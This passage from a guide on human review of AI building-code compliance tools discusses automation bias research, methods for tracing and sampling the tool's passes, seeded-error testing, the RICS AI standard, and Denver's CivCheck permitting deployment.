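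A third arrangement hides the tool's verdict and shows only the material it found, such as a line from the window schedule beside the text of the rule. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested something similar with people recruited online, who judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups, and focused on 280 sentences for which the checker's confidence was lowest.

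People working alone were right on 69.3% of these sentences. People who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 73.3%, and no other display significantly improved accuracy. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the checker's hidden verdict was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, so they did no measurable harm. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those working alone when it was wrong.

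In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task with practice, and the quotations no longer helped them. An experienced examiner may likewise gain nothing from seeing extracted evidence.

The evidence a tool extracts can also lead an examiner to repeat the tool's mistake. An examiner who saw the escape rule beside "36 by 48 inches" might multiply the two numbers, as the tool did.

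Some researchers have suggested that tools present support for more than one answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that existing forms of cognitive forcing explain only the machine's decision and say nothing useful about the alternatives. Tests of related ideas have had modest results. When Jain and colleagues showed people opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate", their accuracy did not change significantly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing an AI model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's answer was right. The 5.3-point gain on questions where it was wrong was not significant.

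All this supports certifiers deciding before they see the tool's output on the few items where a missed violation could kill someone, and looking at the tool's evidence before its verdict on the rest. The psychological evidence for deciding first is mixed, but the practical case is stronger because a certifier who has written down a measurement and its source has at least examined the item.

### Explanations and confidence figures

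Many of the tool's verdicts will come with an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with it when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong |
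|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources by themselves helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The rates for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had gotten wrong in a pilot.

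Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Those who opened one spent an extra minute on the question. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to open the sources, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. A code section cited in a compliance report is a source of this kind, and an examiner who does not look it up is reassured by the citation without checking whether it supports the tool's finding.

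*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a plain display of AI advice with a richer one. With the richer display, people accepted correct advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6%, up from 56.2%). They followed the advice more without getting better at recognising when it was wrong. Because three-quarters of the advice was correct, they still made more correct decisions on average. The same could happen in plan review, where an examiner might agree with a well-presented tool more often, make more correct decisions overall and still miss more violations.

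Written reasoning may also weaken the protection that expertise gives against over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the over-reliance rate was 66% for tutors and 76% for the others. When it gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased AI answers removed much of the benefit that physicians got from AI, and that adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

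An explanation is more useful when it makes checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. According to *AI Watchdog*, the paper's five studies, with 731 participants in total, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. An explanation such as "Pass, 12.0 square feet, window schedule, sheet A-601" meets that condition better than a paragraph on why escape windows matter.

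Showing a tool's confidence has a poor record of protecting people from its wrong answers. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, seeing only the checker's verdict did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the verdict was wrong, but seeing it with a confidence score did. Among the more practised participants, the full display with confidence made people less accurate overall than those working alone. The scores themselves were fairly accurate, so the problem was how people used them.

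People can also give confident advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists presented by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard. The radiologists' average accuracy did not improve with AI assistance, because they discounted its output too heavily. Uncertain AI advice made their performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing AI advice only when the clinician is unsure.

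Jain and colleagues let an AI checker judge the sentences where its confidence was high and gave people the rest. Together they were right 89.3% of the time, or 91.3% when the people also saw the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. A certifier who signs for the whole design can't leave the high-confidence items entirely to the tool, but can check the low-confidence ones first.

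A tool's high confidence in a result doesn't justify skipping the check. The tool could correctly read "36 by 48" from the schedule with almost complete confidence, and the window could still fail to comply.

### Which passes to trace

An examiner who checks only the four flagged items may find unnecessary flags but cannot find missed violations, because those are all among the items the tool passed. The missed violations therefore remain in the design.

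To trace a pass, the examiner finds the reported value on the drawing, then reads the rule to see whether it concerns that value. It also helps to ask what the tool had to assume to reach its result. For the window, the answer would be that the listed size is the clear opening, which anyone who knows windows would question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested similar prompts on 214 people who were reviewing an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental workload. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though participants thought it more helpful, and using both prompts together may have been no better or even worse.

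The examiner has time to trace 12 of the 48 passes left after step 3, at about five minutes each. The examiner should choose them by considering both how serious a failure would be and how weak the tool is on that type of rule.

| | Tool has a good record on this type of rule | Tool is weak or has no record |
|---|---|---|
| **A failure could kill or trap someone** | Decide first, with a quick measurement (a corridor width marked on the plan) | Decide first, from the original documents (an escape window) |
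| **A failure would be cheap or merely inconvenient** | Accept, apart from a few random checks (a ceiling height printed on a section) | Trace if time allows (a count of windows for a ventilation rule) |

Few examiners will know a tool's miss rate for each rule, but they can look for signs that an item was hard for the tool to check. An item deserves suspicion if the information is spread across several sheets, if the tool had to count symbols, if the rule depends on how people will use a room, or if the package does not contain the value.

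The choice of which passes to trace makes a large difference to how many errors the examiner finds. Suppose 7% of the 48 remaining passes, or about 3.4, are wrong. An examiner who traces 12 at random and recognises every error among them will find 0.8 on average. Now suppose 12 of the 48 are of a type on which the tool's passes are wrong 20% of the time, and the other 36 are wrong less than 3% of the time. An examiner who traces those 12 will find an average of 2.4 errors in the same hour, nearly three times as many, and miss about one.

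The examiner may be wrong about what is difficult for the tool, so two or three of the 12 should be chosen at random from the other group. A small random sample with no errors is weak evidence that the tool's passes on a single project are correct. If 7% of passes are wrong, ten random checks will find no error almost half the time. These samples become informative when an office pools them over many projects, and seeded errors (covered in the next section) can supplement them.

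Knowing a tool's weaknesses may help people avoid being misled by them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among possible remedies for automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which describes three experiments on classifying tissue samples, found that a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias.

### When the certifier and the tool disagree

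The examiner has written 4.8 square feet, and the report gives 12.0. People who see a second figure tend to move towards it, and researchers measure how far they move by the *weight of advice*:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final answer. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. In its own experiment, the AI's prediction influenced the pathology experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did.

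An examiner who moved 30% of the way from 4.8 towards 12.0 square feet would settle on about 7.0 and pass the window. Even moving one-eighth of the way would reach the minimum of 5.7. Compromise can be sensible when two people estimate something uncertain, such as the share of tumour cells in a sample, but here one of the figures is not a measurement of the clear opening.

The examiner therefore looks for the document that explains the difference, which in this case is the window schedule. The tool's mistake probably affects every other sliding window in the schedule, so the examiner should check those before moving on. This may take ten minutes and can lead to further findings.

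If the examiner's measurement was wrong, they should correct the finding but keep the original entry, since crossing it out would hide how often the tool was right. If the disagreement is about what the rule means, more measuring won't settle it, so the examiner should ask whoever interprets the code for the department. The examiner should also write a reason for dismissing any of the tool's four flags, because the veterinary radiologists rarely changed their minds.

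### What the surveyors' standard requires

The most detailed professional rules on recording such decisions are in the surveyors' AI standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025). It binds members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) worldwide, including those who work in building control, and the firms that RICS regulates, but not architects or American plan examiners who are not members. Ward (2026) points out in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that members do not have to use AI.

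The standard applies when an AI system's output has a "material impact" on a surveying service, for example by forming a significant part of an opinion or recommending which part of a building to investigate. A tool's assessment of an escape window would surely have a material impact if the surveyor relied on it. The standard defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. A tool that uses AI to read drawings fits that definition, but a simple fixed-rule checker might not.

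RICS uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, to which there may be acceptable alternatives. The standard's requirements on reliability, records and clients nearly all use "must", but surveyors have some freedom in how they meet them.

| Subject | Mandatory | Left to the member or firm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the standard applies | Record a finding of material impact, with reasons | Judging whether the impact is material |
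| Reliability of an output | Decide in writing, covering assumptions, main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce them, and whether the output is fit for its purpose | How to test the output |
| Responsibility | A named, qualified surveyor prepares or supervises the decision and accepts responsibility for using the output | Who that is |
| Automated or high-volume outputs | Check random samples at regular intervals | The size of the sample and the interval |
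| Clients, before using AI | Tell them in writing when and why the firm will use AI; the contract must also explain how to contest its use and seek redress | Whether clients can opt out |
| Clients, afterwards | Tell them in writing if an output is not fit for its purpose; on request, explain the system's limits and the decisions about reliability | How much detail to give |

Pullinger and Rowlands accept that a written decision on every output is generally unnecessary when a system produces them in large numbers. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust stress in an article for RICS that the firm is still accountable for each one. A compliance report with 60 verdicts could well count as high-volume use. If a surveyor checked five of the 56 passes at random, the chance of including the bedroom window would be about 9%. The surveyor could follow the rule on sampling and still sign for a window that nobody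 had checked. Random samples are good for estimating a tool's error rate, but the certifier has to select the life-safety items deliberately.

The duty to write down assumptions is more likely to reveal the problem with the window, because a surveyor who had to complete the sentence "This result assumes that..." would have a reason to ask where the 12 square feet came from. But a firm could paste the same assumptions into every file, and the standard does not prescribe a test of whether anyone thought about them.

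### A sample record

A useful record lets another professional repeat the check without asking the person who made it. It has to identify the exact documents and versions, and it should keep the certifier's own result separate from the tool's. North Carolina's guidelines on reproducing AI outputs are consistent with this approach. A second professional could test the record below in a few minutes by opening the three documents it cites and checking that the manufacturer's figures are for the window in the schedule.

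Writing this much about all 60 items would use up the time that the tool saves. The full form suits failures, disagreements and life-safety items. For an ordinary traced pass, one line with the rule, the value and the sheet is enough. The examiner should list the 36 items accepted without checking as "accepted unchecked". The project details here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Window W-04, upstairs bedroom 2, used as the escape opening |
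| Rule | Residential code, 2021 edition, section R310.2; no local amendment to this section |
| Requirement | Clear opening of at least 5.7 sq ft, 24 in high and 20 in wide |
| Documents | Elevation A-201, revision C; window schedule A-601, revision C; manufacturer's data sheet for the listed model, March 2026 |
| Examiner's result before opening the tool's verdict | **Fail.** 33 in wide × 21 in high = 693 sq in = 4.8 sq ft. Too small in area and height. Written 6 October 2026, 10:20 |
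| How the examiner measured it | Manufacturer's figures for the lower sash fully raised; elevation confirms that the upper half is fixed |
| Tool's result | Pass, 12.0 sq ft, from schedule A-601. Tool version 4.2, run 5 October 2026. Opened 11:15 |
| What the tool assumed | That the listed size, 36 × 48 in, is the clear opening |
| Reason for the difference | The listed size is that of the whole window unit |
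| Decision | Does not comply. Applicant to propose a window that meets all three minimums and supply its data sheet |
| Related items | W-05 in bedroom 3 is the same model and also fails. No other sliding windows serve bedrooms |
| Still uncertain | Nothing on this item |
| Examiner and time spent | J. Rivera, plan examiner; 20 minutes, including W-05 |

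## How firms and building departments can keep review effective

Rivera's supervisor can read the record of the bedroom window and repeat the measurement, but can't tell from it how many other undersized windows Rivera has passed. To find out, the department has to recheck items its staff passed, or give staff drawings it knows contain violations. A design firm can do the same with drawings its architects are about to seal.

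### Checking a sample of passes

In a *blind re-review*, a second examiner judges an item without seeing the tool's verdict or the first examiner's decision. Someone outside the review team picks the items at random from everything the office passed over a period such as the last year. They should mix in some items the first examiner rejected, because a second examiner who knows every item passed will expect to find no problems. A third person settles disagreements by checking the drawings against the building code.

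Suppose the second examiner finds no missed violations in 60 passes. Some of the passes outside the sample could still be wrong. If *p* is the true share of wrong passes, the chance that *n* random passes contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 5% for 60 passes and about 1% for 300. At ten minutes an item, the larger sample takes 50 hours.

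Both bounds are shares of passed items. The miss rate, which is the share of violations that examiners fail to catch, can be much higher. Suppose the office passes 10,000 items a year and its examiners find 400 violations. If 1% of the passes are wrong, 100 violations got through, and the miss rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%. If 5% are wrong, which is still compatible with a clean sample of 60, 500 got through and the examiners missed 56% of violations, more than they found.

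The calculation assumes that the passes are independent, so 60 items from two applications by the same architect provide much less evidence than 60 items from 60 applications. It also assumes that the second examiner catches every violation. If the examiner misses 30% of them, the bound for 300 clean passes rises from 1% to 1.4%.

A similar federal rule already covers American laboratories that read cervical smears. A supervisor or similarly qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technicians judge negative, including both random cases and patients at higher risk. A building department could likewise add to its random sample some life-safety items that its tool checks poorly. It should report the two samples separately, because the bounds above can be calculated only from the random one.

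### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

An *override* is a decision by the examiner that differs from the tool's result. The software can log overrides automatically, so they are easy to count, but there may be few of them either because the tool is accurate or because nobody is checking its results.

If examiners override 20 of the tool's 1,000 passes, the tool may have made 20 mistakes, all of which they caught, or it may have made 70, of which they missed 50. Blind re-review of a random sample of the other 980 passes can distinguish between these cases. If a sample of 300 contains 15 errors, or 5%, the 980 probably contain about 49, and the examiners caught roughly 20 of 69 errors, or 29%.

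A high override rate is also ambiguous, since examiners may be correcting a poor tool or dismissing a good one. The office should count overridden flags separately from overridden passes, because an examiner who often rejects flags and never questions a pass may be avoiding work. It should also compare the tool's verdicts with final decisions rather than rely on examiners' comments, since Seattle's reviewers did not comment on every verdict they disagreed with. If overrides halve over a year in which the vendor changed nothing, a supervisor should suspect that examiners are paying less attention.

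### Seeded errors

Blind re-review relies on the second examiner being right, whereas whoever plants a seeded error knows the answer in advance. If examiners find 12 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but 20 is a small number. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of

( *f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

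where *f* is the share found, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96. For 12 out of 20, it runs from about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, it narrows to between 50% and 69%. An office should pool results across examiners and months before drawing conclusions, and it has no basis for ranking a colleague who found 15 above one who found 12.

Seeds that the tool wrongly passes are especially useful because the office can use them to measure the share of the tool's misses that examiners overlook. That share determines whether the tool does more good than harm. In this example, examiners overlooked 8 of 20 such seeds, or 40%, with a range of 22% to 61%. The break-even share was about 70% for a tool that misses 43% of violations and an examiner who misses 30% alone, so this office would do better with the tool even at the top of the range. The 30% was a guess, but the office can measure it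 by giving the same seeds to examiners who work without the tool.

The first versions of closed applications are a good source of violations, because they contain the ones that designers later corrected. These are more realistic than any a supervisor would invent. But examiners caught all of them, so the set leaves out violations that people tend to miss. Cases from blind re-review and site inspections can fill that gap.

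A seeded error must never reach a builder. The safest arrangement uses copies of closed projects in a system that can't issue permits. Staff give each project an invented address and remove the original names and seals, so that nobody circulates an altered drawing under an engineer's seal. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the seeded errors and tells the examiner about each one as soon as the examiner has decided. At the end of the exercise, that person accounts for every copy and deletes it. Examiners should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests. They may still recognise a copied project and take more care over it, and the result then overstates how well they normally work.

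Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Their software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they found the picture and removes it. In 2015, years after American checkpoints had adopted this software, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items past them in 67 of 70 tests. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and searches, while an inserted picture tests only the person at the X-ray screen. Similarly, a department that plants errors only in window schedules will not learn whether its examiners read fire-wall details.

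Seeded errors may also help people practise. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that volunteers miss rare targets in luggage pictures. In 2007 they found that short spells with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

### When the applicant and the department use the same tool

In Denver, applicants upload their documents to CivCheck, review the entries it generates and can override them. City staff then receive an AI-generated report, according to Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). An examiner who relied only on that report would be repeating the applicant's check.

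Suppose a tool misses 43 of 100 violations in a set of drawings. The applicant corrects the 57 it flags and files the drawings. The department runs the same tool and gets a clean report, because the applicant has already corrected everything the tool can detect. The report makes the drawings look better than they are, and if both sides accept it, 43 violations remain.

If two checks each missed 43% of errors and their misses were independent, about 18 in 100 errors would get past both (0.43 × 0.43). In general, the number of errors that get past both checks is the number the first misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. The table applies this to several kinds of second check, using the invented miss rates from earlier examples for the human checks.

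| Second check | Violations left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Same tool, output accepted | 43 |
| Examiner who sees the tool's passes and overlooks 80% of its misses | 34 |
| Examiner who reads the drawings first and overlooks half of its misses | 22 |
| Different tool with a 43% miss rate and independent errors | 18 |
| Examiner who reads first and misses 30%, independently of the tool | 13 |

Buying a different tool for the second check does not guarantee independent errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written to the same specification. Across a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two compliance tools could likewise make the same error if both take the size of the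 whole window unit from the schedule, and both might use the same language model to read it.

An office can measure how many violations both tools miss by running them on the same set of known violations. If the second tool misses 30 of the 43 violations that the first missed, using both leaves 30 undetected, not 18. The office then has to weigh the 13 extra catches against a second set of unnecessary flags and the cost of a second licence.

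An examiner who reads the drawings before seeing the tool's results will probably make different mistakes from the tool, since someone who has handled windows knows that only half of some windows opens. This takes longer, so departments should reserve it for life-safety items. They should also ask the vendor to list every entry that an applicant changed by hand, because an applicant who overrides a correct reading may get a noncompliant design past the tool.

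### Workload in Denver

A department's workload affects how many of these checks it can do. Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* describes a five-year, $4.6 million contract for CivCheck in a city that receives close to 1,000 applications a month. The council approved the contract in March 2026, and the city can spend no more than that amount under it, according to Denver7's *Woman who faced months-long wait with Denver permitting now part of company*. Council member Flor Alvidrez cast the only vote against it. Sequeira reports that she worried about inaccurate AI, and that local architects and developers had told her it might not handle complex zoning codes and unusual sites.

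The city wants to accept 80% of applications in the first round. Officials have variously put the existing share at roughly 30%, 37% and 38%. Reports also differ on whether "accept" means finding an application complete at intake or approving the design. A target for design approvals would be much more worrying.

Denver has also promised to finish its part of each review within 180 days. What Works Cities, a programme that helps city governments use data, says the limit covers the city's cumulative review time, and applicants can receive up to $10,000 in refunded fees if the city misses it. Meanwhile, the planning department that works with the permitting office has 251 budgeted positions in 2026, down 19% from 310 in 2025. Colorado Politics links citywide layoffs to a $250 million budget deficit, not to the tool.

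The city argues that screening frees staff for harder reviews. Robert Peek of the Denver Permitting Office said that saving even five to ten minutes per application would be a huge help. Across 12,000 applications a year, that is 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or at most about one full-time position, so it could not make up for the 59 positions lost. Fewer review rounds could save much more. If an application has the same chance of acceptance in every round, raising that chance from 38% to 80% cuts the average from 2.6 rounds to 1.25, which roughly halves the number of reviews staff do. This estimate is rough because the easy problems will tend to disappear first, leaving harder reviews.

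In a survey reported by the City of Seattle, 11 of 13 reviewers agreed that CivCheck would help applicants submit more complete packages, and one wrote that the tool left more time for complicated code issues. But three thought it would not speed up approvals, and structural reviewers were more sceptical than others about AI's ability to assess complex engineering. Staff in a focus group warned that reviewers might look only at the items on the checklist.

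Denver's targets could make that worse. An examiner can raise first-round acceptance by asking for fewer corrections. The city may owe a refund if a review is late, but it pays nothing that year if a review misses a violation. Peek told Route Fifty that the office would measure the tool's effect by data such as the number of review cycles and first-round acceptances, neither of which measures missed violations. Checking a random sample of 300 passes would take 50 hours a year, or 2.5% to 5% of the time the tool would save at Peek's figure of five to ten minutes.

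Peek also told council members that results elsewhere included "99% alignment with reviewer expectations". Colorado Politics quotes the figure without a method, a sample size or a list of the checks involved. The figure could refer to completeness checks, compliance checks or verdicts that no reviewer disputed. Officials named Seattle among the cities using such tools, and its published figures were lower. If 5% of checks involved a real violation and every disagreement was a missed violation, a tool with 99% alignment would still miss one violation in five.

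The city has answered doubts about accuracy with Peek's assurance that people would still review the final plans if the tool made mistakes, reported in Denver7's *Denver could turn to artificial intelligence for faster building permitting*. *City of Denver Selects CivCheck to Improve Permitting Efficiency*, from the vendor Clariti, limits the tool's role to supporting intake and finding issues before review. But when the tool went live, Clariti's co-chief executive described it as "a full review" against the city's requirements, including codes and measurements, in CBS Colorado's *Denver may have solved its permitting application issues by integrating AI technology*. An examiner who heard only that description would have more reason to check the plans less.

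It will be hard to tell whether the tool caused any improvement. In the month the tool launched, CBS Colorado reported that major residential projects took an average of 160 days to approve, over three months less than in April, and most of that reduction must have come from something else.

### Keeping skills without the tool

Examiners who rarely check a corridor by hand may get worse at it. The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

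Airline pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots still scanned instruments and controlled the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. If building review works the same way, an examiner who has used an automated tool for years might still measure a window accurately but forget to ask whether the listed size is the clear opening.

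A department can have each examiner review one application a month without the tool. This keeps examiners in the habit of searching for violations, prepares the office for an outage, and, if the application contains known violations, gives a current estimate of the examiner's miss rate. New examiners need more of these unaided reviews. Tools handle simple items such as corridors and stairs best, but beginners learn to find things in a set of drawings by checking those items. If an office leaves all of them to software and has also stopped hiring, in ten years it may have nobody able to judge the difficult cases.

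### Retesting, and what to put in the contract

An office should retest the tool whenever the vendor updates it or the building code changes. It can keep a set of old items with known answers, run the new version on them, and compare the results rule by rule. When the code changes, someone has to revise the answers first, or the tool will score well for applying the old edition.

Bellevue, Washington, has published a case study of a similar exercise. Its intake assistant, made by Govstream.ai, processed 276 building permits from 2025 and correctly identified 96% of the required documents, according to the City of Bellevue (2026). The exercise tested completeness, but a city could replay old violations in the same way. The city expects further rule refinement to improve results. Bellevue should test the refined rules on permits that the vendor has never seen.

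This work needs staff. The City of Seattle estimates that a full deployment would need a full-time manager at first and a half- to three-quarter-time manager later, plus continuous tuning by CivCheck.

A city has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract. The City of Everett, Washington, has an AI permitting contract that provides for a pilot of at most 12 weeks, with a kickoff workshop where staff and the vendor, Govstream, agree on success criteria. Setting the criteria after signing gives a city some flexibility, but a city that wants miss rates among them should write them into the contract.

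| Contract term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Publish the miss rate for each type of rule, as missed violations over real violations, with both counts | A vendor could otherwise report agreement across all checks |
| Publish the rate of unnecessary flags too | A tool that flags everything misses nothing |
| Let the city choose the test items and keep them secret | The vendor cannot tune the tool to them |
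| Give notice of every update, and let the city delay it until after a retest | The tested version may differ from the one in use |
| Tell every customer about a known error within days | One faulty rule can affect every city that uses it |
| List the items the tool did not check | Silence can look like a pass |

Showing that a tool rarely misses violations takes many examples. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 10% of violations of one rule, a city must test it on 29 known violations if it misses none, or 46 if it misses one. Testing all 67 of Seattle's compliance checks this way would take nearly 2,000 known violations, even if the tool missed none. No small city could assemble that many, but cities that use the same model code could share test items for common rules, such as those for escape windows. Each city would still have to test the tool on its own local amendments.

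Vendors may object that publishing results for each rule shows dishonest applicants which violations are likely to get through. This is a fair concern, and a city could address it by publishing results only for broader groups of rules. It would still need to give its examiners the results for each rule so they can decide which passes to trace.

### Mandatory checks and voluntary ones

The measures described so far are voluntary, so an office can drop them when it is busy. For structural designs in British Columbia, however, the provincial regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, requires a documented independent review before construction. The reviewer must be a registered professional with suitable experience who did not work on the design, but may belong to the same firm. The reviewer examines the design's main assumptions and how loads travel to the ground, and recalculates a representative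 sample of the parts.

A mandatory check also protects careful firms from competitors who would save money by skipping it. At Hartford, the city did not insist on its usual peer review. If the rule had allowed no exceptions, a second engineer would at least have looked at the roof design.

Voluntary quality control is easier to adapt than compulsory review. A firm can spend an afternoon on the one unusual staircase in a project and almost none on twenty standard corridors. It can also plant errors to test its checks, which a rule about individual projects does not require. Offices that must check everything may come to treat the checks as paperwork, and engineers in Japan complained of unnecessary demands after peer review became compulsory there.

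The rules also differ in how independent the second check has to be. Britain requires a separate organisation to analyse its most complex highway bridges without the designer's calculations. British Columbia allows the check to be done by a colleague at the same firm, who may know the designer's habits and use the same software. If that colleague starts from the designer's computer model, a brace missing from the model will be missing from both calculations.
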